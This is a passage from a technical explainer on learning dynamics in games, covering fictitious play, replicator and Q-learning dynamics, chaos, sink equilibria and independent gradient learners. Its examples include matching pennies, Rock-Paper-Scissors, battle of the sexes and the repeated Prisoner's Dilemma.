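Both players also earn more on average in the cycle than in equilibrium. The cycle avoids the three outcomes in which neither player earns anything, so exactly one player earns 1 in every round. In the long run, each player's average payoff stays between about 0.41 and 0.59, compared with 1/3 in equilibrium. Payoffs above the equilibrium level are not enough to show that agents are cooperating through threats, because these players earn them without being in equilibrium and keep no record of who did what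 in which round.

People do not closely follow the prediction of fictitious play. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports an experiment in which fixed pairs played one of two three-by-three games, only one of which had an equilibrium that should be stable under learning. Average play was close to equilibrium in both games, despite strong cycles in the data.

### Average play and actual play

Most convergence results for fictitious play concern players' average play over time. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) calls this weak convergence, and reserves strong convergence for cases where the strategies players use in each round approach equilibrium. In matching pennies, only the averages converge. The players never randomise, so an opponent who knew the rule and the history could win every round by predicting their moves.

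Fudenberg and Kreps give a more striking example, a version of the game called battle of the sexes.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the mixed equilibrium, the row player chooses Top and the column player chooses Left, each with probability 2/3, and both earn 2/3 on average. Suppose instead that the players use fictitious play, and each starts with a tally of 1 for the other's first action (Top or Left) and √2 for the second. Because the game and the starting tallies are symmetric, the players always switch actions at the same time. They play Top and Left twice, then Bottom and Right once, and repeat this forever. Their frequencies approach the equilibrium probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, but both earn zero in every round.

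The failure is obvious from the joint record of moves but can't be detected from each agent's action frequencies alone. An observer should therefore count how often each pair of actions occurs and compare what the agents earn with what they would earn in equilibrium.

Such perfect miscoordination is rare in games where each player has two actions. Fudenberg and Kreps note that for almost all payoffs in such games, the players' moves become uncorrelated in the long run. Sela and Herreiner (1999), in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, found that players with unlimited memory almost surely coordinate in pure coordination games where failing to coordinate gives both players zero. But Foster and Young, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, constructed coordination games in which fictitious play fails, and showed that players do better if they gradually forget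 the past and occasionally make random moves.

Fictitious players' moves also become correlated in Rock-Paper-Scissors. From most starting tallies, they eventually almost never tie, and their joint play approaches the coarse correlated equilibrium described earlier.

Smoothed fictitious play can make players' actual behaviour converge. Fudenberg and Kreps let each player's payoffs vary slightly from round to round in a way only that player sees, so a best response looks random to the opponent. They proved that in two-by-two games whose only equilibrium is mixed, this learning converges to it with probability one. A common alternative replaces the best response with the Boltzmann policy's exponential formula. A matcher who believes the opponent will play heads with probability 0.52 always plays heads under ordinary fictitious play. With the exponential formula at temperature 0.1, the matcher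 plays heads with probability 0.69, and this falls towards one half as the belief does.

The target of the smoothed rule is the quantal-response equilibrium, which differs slightly from a Nash equilibrium. Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, show that a low enough temperature keeps it within any chosen gap of a Nash equilibrium. Their upper bound on the number of rounds needed to get within a gap of ε grows as 1/ε² if the players see each other's mixed strategies. If they see only their own payoffs, as independent learners do, it grows slightly faster than 1/ε⁸. Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by 4 in the first case and by more than 256 in the second.

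### How long convergence takes

In the matching pennies example, the gap is 0.4 after 10 rounds and about 0.044 after 990. It shrinks roughly as t^(−1/2), where t is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. This is because the total gap grows by about one per run, and t rounds contain only about √(2t) runs.

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap shrinks at least this fast in every zero-sum game. Robinson's proof implied a much weaker general guarantee. For a game with m rows and n columns, the guaranteed exponent is −1/(m + n − 2), or −1/18 when each player has ten actions.

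Daskalakis and Pan refuted the strong form of the conjecture in 2014. They used a game in which the row player earns 1 if both players choose the same one of n actions and 0 otherwise. When several actions tied as best responses, they picked whichever slowed convergence, and obtained a rate of t^(−1/n). This left open whether the conjecture held with an ordinary tie-breaking rule. It does hold for this game if each player breaks ties by a fixed order of priority.

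*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) settled the matter with a ten-action game in which no ties occur after the first round and the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3). The game links three copies of Rock-Paper-Scissors. The players stay in one copy for a long time before moving to the next, and the payoffs between copies undo earlier progress, so the players start each copy almost afresh.

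Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this by building, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a zero-sum game in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first round. At that rate, the players need 2^k times as many rounds to halve the gap. Each game contains the previous one, plus extra actions that repeatedly return the players to an earlier stage of that previous game. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and verified it in the proof-checking language Lean.

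| k | Actions per player | Rounds needed to halve the gap | Rounds needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |
| 3 | 11 | 8 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| 4 | 20 | 16 times as many | 10,000 times as many |
| 8 | 76 | 256 times as many | 100 million times as many |

So no single power of t guarantees a speed of convergence for all zero-sum games. But the constructed games are extreme. In the game for k = 3, the payoffs range from about 3 million down to less than 10⁻²³. For k = 4, the first phase alone lasts about 10⁶⁷ rounds, far longer than any experiment. Abernethy and colleagues also caution that a slower rate need not mean a larger gap at a given time. The rate describes long-run behaviour, so anyone who wants to know how close a particular run is to equilibrium has to measure the gap.

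Slow convergence doesn't require such strange payoffs. Panageas and colleagues studied games in which both players always receive the same payoff, so that they have no conflict at all. They built a family of these games with one equilibrium each, and proved that the time needed to get near it grows faster than exponentially with the number of actions, however ties are broken. Their six-action example is small enough to follow by hand:

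| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **2** | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **6** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting from the outcome with a payoff of 1, the players move through every payoff in order up to 11, the equilibrium payoff. If they break ties in favour of the new action, they spend 76 rounds at 5, 455 at 6 and 3,186 at 7. They reach 10 in round 258,610 and stay there for almost 2.3 million rounds. The column player could get 11 immediately by switching from column 3 to column 4. But column 3 has built up a total of about 2.3 million from earlier rounds, when column 4 would have earned nothing, and the gap shrinks by only 1 per round.

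The stay at 10 is a metastable phase. Someone who stopped the experiment after a million rounds would have seen the same pair of moves more than 740,000 times in a row. Because fictitious play provably converges in this game, they might reasonably take that pair for the equilibrium. Checking whether either player could gain by switching would immediately show the mistake. When the answer can't be read from a payoff table, training a new agent to exploit the others can serve the same purpose.

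## What to expect from replicator dynamics and value learners

A fictitious player switches completely to another action as soon as that action becomes the best response to the tally. Many learning agents instead shift probability gradually towards actions that have yielded high rewards. The standard model of this gradual change is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978 to describe evolution. In biology, a strategy spreads when the animals that use it leave more offspring than average.

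Let xᵢ be the share of a population that uses action i, or the probability that a single agent chooses it. Let rᵢ be what the action earns on average against the others' current behaviour, and let r̄ be the average of these payoffs, weighted by the shares. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

An action's growth rate is therefore its advantage over the average, and an action with probability zero stays at zero.

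In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both players start with the same probability x of cooperating. Defecting earns 1 + x more than cooperating, so the equation becomes dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x). Its solution is

x²/(1 − x²) = K e^(−2t)

where K depends on the starting point. If the players start at 0.9, the probability of cooperation is 0.60 at time 1, 0.27 at time 2 and 0.10 at time 3. It always falls to zero, but it falls slowly at first if almost nobody defects. It takes 1.3 units of time to reach one half from 0.9, and 4.8 units from 0.9999.

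In Rock-Paper-Scissors, by contrast, play circles the equilibrium unless it starts there. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and both players use the same probabilities. The growth rate of rock is then the probability of scissors minus that of paper, and the other two actions follow the same pattern. The three growth rates add up to zero, so the product of the three probabilities never changes. This product is largest at the equilibrium, where it equals 1/27, so play that starts elsewhere can never get there. From a start of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, each action's probability swings between 0.50 and 0.19 forever, but its average over each loop is exactly one third.

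### Which equilibria attract

A rest point is a set of probabilities at which the equation produces no change. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, because all the actions in use earn the same payoff. But some rest points are not equilibria. For example, universal cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a rest point only because there are no defectors whose share could grow.

A rest point is stable if play that starts close enough to it stays close, and attracting if such play also returns to it. Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. At a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium, some unused action would earn more than the average, so even a tiny probability of using it would grow. A strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by switching alone, is always attracting. Near it, all other actions earn less than the ones in use, so their probabilities shrink.

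Not every Nash equilibrium is stable. In the battle of the sexes game from the discussion of fictitious play, let x be the probability of Top and y the probability of Left. The equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2 − 3x)

The mixed equilibrium is at x = y = 2/3. Players that start with x equal to y move towards it, but any difference between x and y grows. If x is larger, the players end at Top and Right, and if y is larger, at Bottom and Left. Each of these two strict equilibria has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learning ends there. The payoffs determine the basins.

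A mixed equilibrium can be attracting when members of a single population play each other. Suppose a win in Rock-Paper-Scissors is worth *a*, a tie 1 and a loss 0. Choosing each action a third of the time is the equilibrium for every *a* above 1. Under the replicator equation, the population spirals towards this even mix if *a* is above 2 and away from it if *a* is between 1 and 2. When *a* is above 2, the even mix is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that a small group of deviants cannot invade it. *Understanding Individual Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2025) describes such strategies as attracting rest points.

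*An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* reports a test of this prediction with groups of 12 people who played 100 rounds. Groups strayed far from an even split more often when a was 1.1 than when it was 2 or 4. The dynamics explain this difference between the games, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts none.

### Recurrence and chaos

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proved that the circling in Rock-Paper-Scissors is typical of two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action. In these games, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property known as recurrence. The result covers a family of learning rules that includes the replicator equation.

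The proof tracks how much more each action would have earned in total than a benchmark action. How fast these differences change depends only on the opponent's probabilities. As a result, a region of starting points can change shape as the players learn, but its volume stays the same, so it can never shrink to a point. A quantity similar to the constant product in Rock-Paper-Scissors keeps the differences bounded. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that bounded motion that preserves volume must keep returning close to where it has been.

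The volume part of the argument does not require a zero-sum game, so when two agents learn separately under the replicator equation, an equilibrium that mixes all their actions cannot attract them in any game.

If no equilibrium of a zero-sum game uses every action, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and keep cycling among the rest. They settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure, meaning that nobody randomises. Mertikopoulos and colleagues also showed that each player's average regret shrinks in inverse proportion to time while play keeps cycling, so low regret is not evidence that behaviour has settled.

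Their theorem assumes continuous time, but software learns in steps. At each step, the agent multiplies each probability by e^(ηrᵢ), where η is the learning rate, and rescales them to add up to 1. In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors with a fixed η, each step lowers the product of the two players' six probabilities unless play is already at equilibrium, so play spirals outwards instead of following a closed loop.

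Large steps can also destabilise learning that would otherwise converge. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* gives an example with two equal groups, one learning three times as fast as the other. The system converges at low learning rates but becomes unstable or chaotic when both rates rise by the same factor.

Chaos means that tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially, which makes long-range prediction impossible in practice. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found it in Rock-Paper-Scissors under the replicator equation, which has no randomness. In their version, a tie pays ε to one player and −ε to the other. The game is still zero-sum, and in equilibrium each player still chooses each action with probability one third. With ε = 0, all the paths they simulated were regular. With ε = 0.25,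 they compared starting points that differed only in how the first player divided half of its probability between paper and scissors. Learning was chaotic when paper started at 1%, 2% or 3%, and regular at 4% or 5%. From the 1% start, small differences doubled about every 14 units of time.

None of this is visible in average payoffs, because every path earns the equilibrium payoff in the long run. Sato and colleagues argued that regular cycles would not last between capable players, because a player who could extrapolate the cycle would exploit it. They conjectured that sufficiently sophisticated learners end up either in equilibrium or in chaos.

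When the two tie payoffs add up to less than zero, the game is no longer zero-sum, and the players move from almost always choosing rock to almost always choosing paper, then scissors. They stay with each choice for longer than the previous one, as in Shapley's game under fictitious play.

*Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports chaos even in games with only two actions per player.

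### Why the equation describes learning agents

Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin connected the replicator equation to individual learning in 1997. They used a simple reinforcement rule called Cross learning, in which payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After choosing action i and receiving r, the agent makes two changes:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + λr(1 − xᵢ)

xⱼ ← xⱼ − λr xⱼ for every other action j

Here λ is the learning rate. Every positive payoff makes the chosen action more likely, and larger payoffs have a stronger effect. The agent chooses action i with probability xᵢ. This probability rises by λrᵢ(1 − xᵢ) when the agent chooses i and falls by λrⱼxᵢ when it chooses another action j. The expected change is therefore λxᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), which is the replicator equation multiplied by λ.

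For example, if the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs are divided by 5 to put them between 0 and 1, and both agents cooperate half the time, cooperating earns 0.3 on average and defecting earns 0.6. With λ = 0.1, an agent's probability of cooperating rises by 0.015 on average after it cooperates and falls by 0.03 on average after it defects. Each happens half the time, so the expected change per round is −0.0075.

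When λ is small, the random changes average out, so the agent follows the equation closely for a while. A single run with larger steps can depart from it. Rudd-Jones and colleagues caution that the replicator equation leaves out much of what happens in practical training, including random exploration, noisy updates and neural network approximations.

Karl Tuyls and co-authors derived a related equation from Q-learning with Boltzmann exploration in 2003. Under the Boltzmann policy at temperature T, the difference between two Q-values fixes the ratio of the two actions' probabilities:

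Qⱼ − Qᵢ = T ln(xⱼ/xᵢ)

A change in Q-values therefore translates directly into a change in behaviour. Now suppose that every Q-value moves at rate α towards its new evidence, rᵢ + γ · max Q. The part γ · max Q is the same for all actions, so it cancels when one compares them. This leaves

dxᵢ/dt = (α/T) xᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) + α xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ ln(xⱼ/xᵢ)

The part before the plus sign is the selection term, which is the replicator equation multiplied by α/T. The rest is the exploration term, which pushes all actions towards equal probability.

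In the Prisoner's Dilemma at T = 1, when both agents cooperate with probability 0.9, selection changes that probability at a rate of −0.17α and exploration at −0.20α, so cooperation falls. At 0.1, selection contributes −0.10α and exploration +0.20α, so cooperation rises. The two terms balance at about 0.23, the quantal-response equilibrium calculated earlier for this temperature.

Sato and Crutchfield, in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, derived almost the same equation for agents whose memory of past payoffs fades. Fading memory has the same effect as the exploration term. It turns the closed loops of ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors into spirals that lead to the equilibrium, but not in every version of the game. When ties paid 0.5 to one player and 0.025 to the second, the agents settled into a fixed cycle. When the second player's tie payoff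 was −0.365, their play became chaotic. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, likewise found that mistakes in learning can produce cycles and chaos, but can also suppress chaos and lead players to the Nash equilibrium.

### The missing update frequency

In 2010, Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls identified a flaw in the derivation from Q-learning. The derivation assumes that the agent updates every action's Q-value in every round, but ordinary Q-learning updates only the Q-value of the action just taken. On average, the Q-value of action i therefore moves at rate αxᵢ, not α.

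The difference is largest for rare actions. Suppose two memoryless agents each cooperate with probability 0.99, with temperature 1 and discount factor 0.8. If the Q-value for cooperating has settled at 14.85, the Q-value for defecting is about 10.25. The new evidence from defecting averages 4.96 + 0.8 × 14.85 = 16.84, so the estimate is too low by about 6.6. According to the equation, the agent corrects this error at the full learning rate in every round, but it actually defects in only one round in a hundred, so the correction is a hundred times slower.

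The equation therefore cannot explain the long-lasting cooperation in the opening example or how the discount factor matters. When actions have different update rates, the term γ · max Q no longer cancels.

Kaisers and Tuyls changed the algorithm to fit the equation. In their frequency-adjusted Q-learning, the agent multiplies the learning rate for the chosen action by b/xᵢ or 1, whichever is smaller, where b is a small constant. Rare actions get larger updates to make up for being updated less often. With b = 0.01, the values for cooperating and defecting in the example both move at an average rate of 0.01α. Because the multiplier is capped at 1, the value of an action with a probability below b still changes more slowly than the others.

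*Learning against Learning* uses the repaired link to prove that the adjusted algorithm converges in games with two agents and two actions, but the proof does not apply to ordinary Q-learning.

Learners also follow the equation more closely when they update in batches, which means keeping their policies fixed for many rounds, averaging the rewards for each action, and then updating all the values at once. According to Goll and colleagues, a model of batch learning agrees well with simulations when batches contain about 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, but not when they are much smaller. They also point out that several later papers use the equation for ordinary Q-learning without mentioning the discrepancy. Anyone who cites the equation to explain trained agents should therefore check which update rule the agents used.

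### How often learning fails to settle

Small games may be misleading, since real agents can have many actions and many opponents. Galla and Farmer (2013), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied learners in two-player games with randomly generated payoffs. In their main simulations, each player had 50 actions. The learners updated all their actions at every step, as the equation assumes.

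Two parameters largely determined the outcome. One was the correlation between the players' payoffs, which is −1 in a zero-sum game, 0 if the payoffs are unrelated and 1 if the players always receive the same amount. The other was the rate at which players forgot past payoffs, divided by how strongly they favoured actions that had done well. This ratio plays the same role as the Boltzmann temperature T and is low for players with long memories who strongly favour the best action.

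At high temperatures, learning converged to a single rest point. At low temperatures, players with positively correlated payoffs settled at one of a huge number of rest points, while those with negatively correlated payoffs often moved in cycles or chaotically. In the most complex run that Galla and Farmer illustrate, some actions were highly likely in occasional bursts but had probabilities as low as 10⁻⁷² at other times. Total payoffs also alternated between calm periods and bursts of rapid change.

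Learning is harder to stabilise with more players. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) calculates when learning converges if each of p players has a very large number of actions. If payoffs are uncorrelated, learning settles at a single stable point only when the temperature, scaled for the size of the game, is above √(e(p − 1)), which is about 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five and 16.5 for 101. In two-player zero-sum games, any amount of forgetting is enough for convergence, but with three or more players, chaos persists if the agents forget slowly.

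Above the threshold, agents converge because they hardly respond to payoffs, so their convergence is only limited reassurance. They settle at quantal-response equilibria, where choice is nearly random at high temperatures. For 101 players at the threshold, the formulas of Sanders and colleagues imply that about two thirds of a player's actions have probabilities within roughly 10% of the typical probability.

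The simulations covered two to five players, with 500 random starting points for each setting. The share of runs that converged ranged from all to none, and the parameter region without convergence grew with the number of players. These figures depend partly on the cutoff, since Sanders and colleagues classified a run as chaotic if it had neither settled nor begun to repeat after 500,000 steps. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, so a metastable phase can be disorderly as well as calm.

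It is also unclear how well random payoffs represent the games people design for AI agents. In a team task, for example, all agents get the same reward, which means their payoffs have a correlation of 1. In the two-player model, this correlation leads to many stable outcomes at low temperatures, so the main uncertainty is which one the agents reach.

### Sink equilibria

If learning need not end at a Nash equilibrium, we need another concept to describe where it ends, and sink equilibria are one proposal. They are defined on a graph with a point for every combination of pure actions. An arrow runs from one combination to another whenever a single player can make that change without lowering its own payoff. A sink equilibrium is a set of combinations in which every member can be reached from every other by following arrows, and no arrow leads out of the set.

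The Prisoner's Dilemma has one sink, mutual defection. The battle of the sexes has two, Top with Right and Bottom with Left. In matching pennies, the four outcomes form a loop, so together they make up a single sink.

*Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) bases its use of sink equilibria on two results from 2023. The first is that in some games, no learning dynamics can have the Nash equilibria as its rest points and also lead to them from every starting point. The second, by Biggar and Shames, is that each set where the replicator dynamics end up contains at least one sink equilibrium. Within such a set, play can keep returning to the same points if one allows arbitrarily small disturbances.

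Hakim and colleagues then calculate how likely play is to reach each sink. In their model, a player's chance of making a switch is proportional to how much the player would gain from it. At Top and Left in the battle of the sexes, either player could gain 1 by switching, so play has a probability of one half of reaching each sink. In Shapley's game, the same rule produces the cycle of six outcomes found under fictitious play.

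Finding the sinks takes little more time than reading the payoff table. But the table grows exponentially with the number of players, and finding the sinks is intractable for some games that can be described more compactly. A large sink may also be of little use for predicting what agents will do. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, the only sink contains all nine outcomes.

Sinks can be more informative about cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if each point on the graph stands for a pair of strategies with memory. Two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium when they are patient enough. But either player can switch to unconditional cooperation without changing their own payoff. The other player then gains by always defecting, and the best reply to that is to defect as well. The grim-trigger pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium but not a sink on its own. In the model of Hakim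 and colleagues, switches that leave a player's payoff unchanged have a vanishingly small probability, so cooperation could last a very long time before breaking down.

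## What to expect from independent gradient learners

The replicator equation describes agents whose strategy is simply a list of probabilities. Most agents trained today, language models included, instead adjust the parameters of a neural network. An independent gradient learner repeatedly moves its own parameters in the direction that would raise its expected payoff fastest if nobody else changed. When all the agents do this at once, the process is simultaneous gradient ascent:

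θᵢ ← θᵢ + η · ∂Vᵢ/∂θᵢ

Here θᵢ stands for agent i's parameters, Vᵢ for its expected payoff given everyone's current parameters, and η for the learning rate, or step size. A lone learner that takes small enough steps climbs a fixed payoff surface and normally ends at a local peak. With several learners, each agent's step changes the surface the others are climbing.

### A game in which step size decides

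Suppose one player picks a number x and earns xy, while the other picks y and earns −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. The first player's gradient is y and the second's is −x, so with learning rate η, each step changes x to x + ηy and y to y − ηx.

In continuous time, x² + y² never changes, because x contributes 2xy to its rate of change and y contributes −2xy. Play therefore circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. In discrete time, each step of size η multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η². At η = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of about 1.005 per step. The table compares step sizes over the same total amount of learning (step size times number of steps).

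| Step size | Steps | Final distance divided by starting distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 145 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1.65 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 1.05 |

The order of the updates also matters. If the second player updates using the first player's new x, the quantity x² + y² + ηxy stays constant, so play remains on a closed curve instead of spiralling outwards.

Matching pennies is the same game with limits on x and y, because each player's probability of heads must stay between 0 and 1. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained several kinds of agents on it. Policy-gradient and tabular Q-learners with small learning rates stayed close to the replicator paths. Neural-network Q-learners moved in expanding cycles, which Rudd-Jones and colleagues attribute to extra noise from the networks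 and their training.

### Two players with two actions

In *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000) studied two players who each choose between two actions and adjust the probabilities by gradient ascent on their own expected payoff. They assumed exact gradients and steps that are either infinitesimal or shrink over time. They proved that the strategies either converge to a Nash equilibrium or keep moving forever, and that even if they keep moving, each player's average payoff converges to its payoff in some Nash equilibrium.

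In these games, each player's gradient is a linear function of the other's probability. If the two slopes have opposite signs, as in matching pennies, and the mixed equilibrium lies inside the square of allowed probabilities, play follows ellipses around it. A path that hits the edge of the square slides along it and ends on the largest ellipse that fits inside. The average payoff around an ellipse equals the payoff at its centre, so average payoffs look like equilibrium payoffs even though the strategies never settle. If the slopes have the same sign, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma and battle of the sexes, play ends at an equilibrium on the edge of the square, unless it starts on a path to the mixed equilibrium.

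This result concerns gradient steps on the probability itself. Neural networks usually adjust something closer to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and this can change the speed of learning enormously. Take the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let both players cooperate with probability p. Gradient ascent on p gives dp/dt = −(1 + p). Gradient ascent on the log-odds gives

dp/dt = −p²(1 − p)²(1 + p)

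The factor p(1 − p) appears twice, once in the gradient of the agent's payoff with respect to the log-odds and once when the change in log-odds is converted to a change in probability. A variant called natural policy gradient rescales the step to remove one of these factors, which leaves the replicator equation. The table gives the time until cooperation falls to one half.

| What the agents follow | Starting at 0.9 | Starting at 0.9999 |
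|---|---|---|
| Gradient on the probability | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Natural policy gradient | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| Gradient on the log-odds | 7.5 | 5,011 |

The unit of time depends on the learning rate, so times are best compared within each row. Log-odds learners that start out almost certain to cooperate take more than 600 times as long to stop cooperating as those that start with a probability of 0.9. For learners that adjust the probability directly, the starting point hardly matters. All six pairs converge to the same equilibrium, so an experiment of fixed length could find cooperation under one rule and defection under the other.

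### The two parts of the Jacobian

For larger games, a useful tool is the Jacobian J, a table of how each player's gradient changes when any player's parameters change. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, split it into two parts:

S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and A = (J − Jᵀ)/2

Here Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The influence of x on y's gradient and that of y on x's gradient are equal in the symmetric part S, and equal in size but opposite in sign in the antisymmetric part A.

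If A is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game, and all the players are in effect climbing one shared function. If S is zero everywhere, Balduzzi and colleagues call the game Hamiltonian, after the equations for frictionless motion in physics. In continuous time, such a game conserves the squared length of the combined gradient, which in the xy game is x² + y². Most games contain both parts. Near a rest point in continuous time, only S can directly change the distance to that point, while A rotates play around it.

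Rotation still matters because real learners take steps of finite size. Suppose the first player chooses x and earns xy − 0.02x², while the second chooses y and earns −xy − 0.02y². Each player now loses by moving away from zero while the other stays there, and in continuous time play spirals in to the equilibrium at zero. With a step size of 0.05, the distance to the equilibrium still shrinks by about 0.07% per step, but with a step size of 0.1 it grows by about 0.1% per step. An experimenter would have to keep the step size below about 0.08 for play to converge to this equilibrium, even though it is stable in continuous time.

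Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a correction, symplectic gradient adjustment, which uses A to turn the combined step. In the xy game, the correction adds −λx to the first player's gradient and −λy to the second's, where λ sets the strength. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the distance to equilibrium shrinks by about 9% per step instead of growing. But each agent needs information about the other's payoff to compute the correction, so the agents are no longer independent learners.

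### Settling away from equilibrium

Gradient learners can also converge to a point that is not an equilibrium. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, give a family of games where this happens. In one of them, the first player chooses x and earns −x² − 2xy, while the second chooses y and earns y²/2 + 2xy. Both learners converge to zero, even though zero is the second player's worst choice when x is zero, since any other y would earn it y²/2 instead of nothing.

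If y drifts slightly above zero, the first player's gradient pushes x below zero. Once x is less than −y/2, the second player's gradient turns negative and y comes back down. The second player would keep moving away from zero if the first stood still, but the first player's movement reverses the second's gradient. If the first player's learning rate is less than half the second's, both move away from zero instead. Both learners' rewards can therefore level off, run after run, at a point where one of them could gain by making any change.

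Mazumdar and colleagues show that such points also exist in zero-sum games, but not in potential games. They also cannot occur in the setting of Singh and colleagues, where a player's payoff is linear in its own probability of choosing an action, so a player with a zero gradient cannot gain by changing that probability. Policies with memory or neural networks generally lack that property.

Gradient learners can also move away from an equilibrium, even in potential games. Suppose one player chooses x, the other chooses y, and both earn 2xy − x²/2 − y²/2. Zero is an equilibrium because a player who moves away from it alone loses. But both can gain by moving away together, and gradient learners do this from almost every starting point. They converge to zero only if they start with x exactly equal to −y. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that gradient learners almost never converge to saddle-point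 equilibria like this one, whether their gradients are exact or noisy.

One study sampled games in which two players jointly steer a simple linear system and each tries to keep its own costs low, drawing 1,000 random systems for each setting of the costs. In the worst settings, about a quarter of the games had a Nash equilibrium that policy gradient would almost surely avoid. This result comes from analysing the Jacobian at the equilibrium, not from training agents. When a single agent controls such a system, policy gradient does find the optimum.

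### Where researchers have proved convergence

The strongest guarantees are for Markov potential games. In a Markov game, players' actions affect which state, or situation, they face next. It is a potential game if one function tracks how much each player gains by changing its whole policy alone. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) treats independent gradient ascent as a natural way to learn equilibria in these games. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that independent natural policy gradient reaches equilibrium policies if the step size is small enough, and notes that ordinary policy gradient also converges but can be very slow.

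Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, bounded the number of updates needed before no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. Once ε is small enough, the bound grows as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in earlier work, so halving ε doubles the bound instead of quadrupling it. The result assumes that agents can evaluate their policies exactly. None of these results determines which equilibrium the agents reach when there are several. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has a potential, but that doesn't guarantee that the repeated game with memory has one.

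In 2020, Constantinos Daskalakis, Dylan Foster and Noah Golowich proved that independent policy gradients can approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum Markov games if one player learns much more slowly than the other. Their guarantee covers only the slower player's policies, averaged over training. In matching pennies, for example, if the matcher learns 100 times more slowly than the mismatcher, with very small steps, the matcher's probability of heads ends up within 0.05 of one half, but the mismatcher's can keep swinging all the way between 0 and 1.

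Independent gradient learners are also guaranteed to converge to a strict equilibrium of a finite game if they start close enough to it, as is the case under the replicator equation. This local result is the relevant one for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the outcome depends heavily on the starting point.

### Why gradient learners defect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of gradient learners on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a discount factor of 0.96. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Each policy has five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

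Agents with this memory can reciprocate, and it is a Nash equilibrium for both to play tit-for-tat. But the ordinary gradient learners ended up defecting after every outcome. Over 50 runs with exact gradients, they averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff for permanent mutual defection.

Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 in the current round whatever its partner does, and the partner's cooperation raises it by 2. Suppose the partner's probability of cooperating is higher by d after the player cooperates than after it defects. Cooperating then lowers the player's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff next round by 2 × 0.96 × d, so it is worthwhile only if d is above about 0.52. Randomly initialised policies rarely reciprocate that strongly. Below the threshold, an agent's gradient lowers all its probabilities of cooperating, including the one after its partner cooperates,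 so reciprocity disappears before it can become strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

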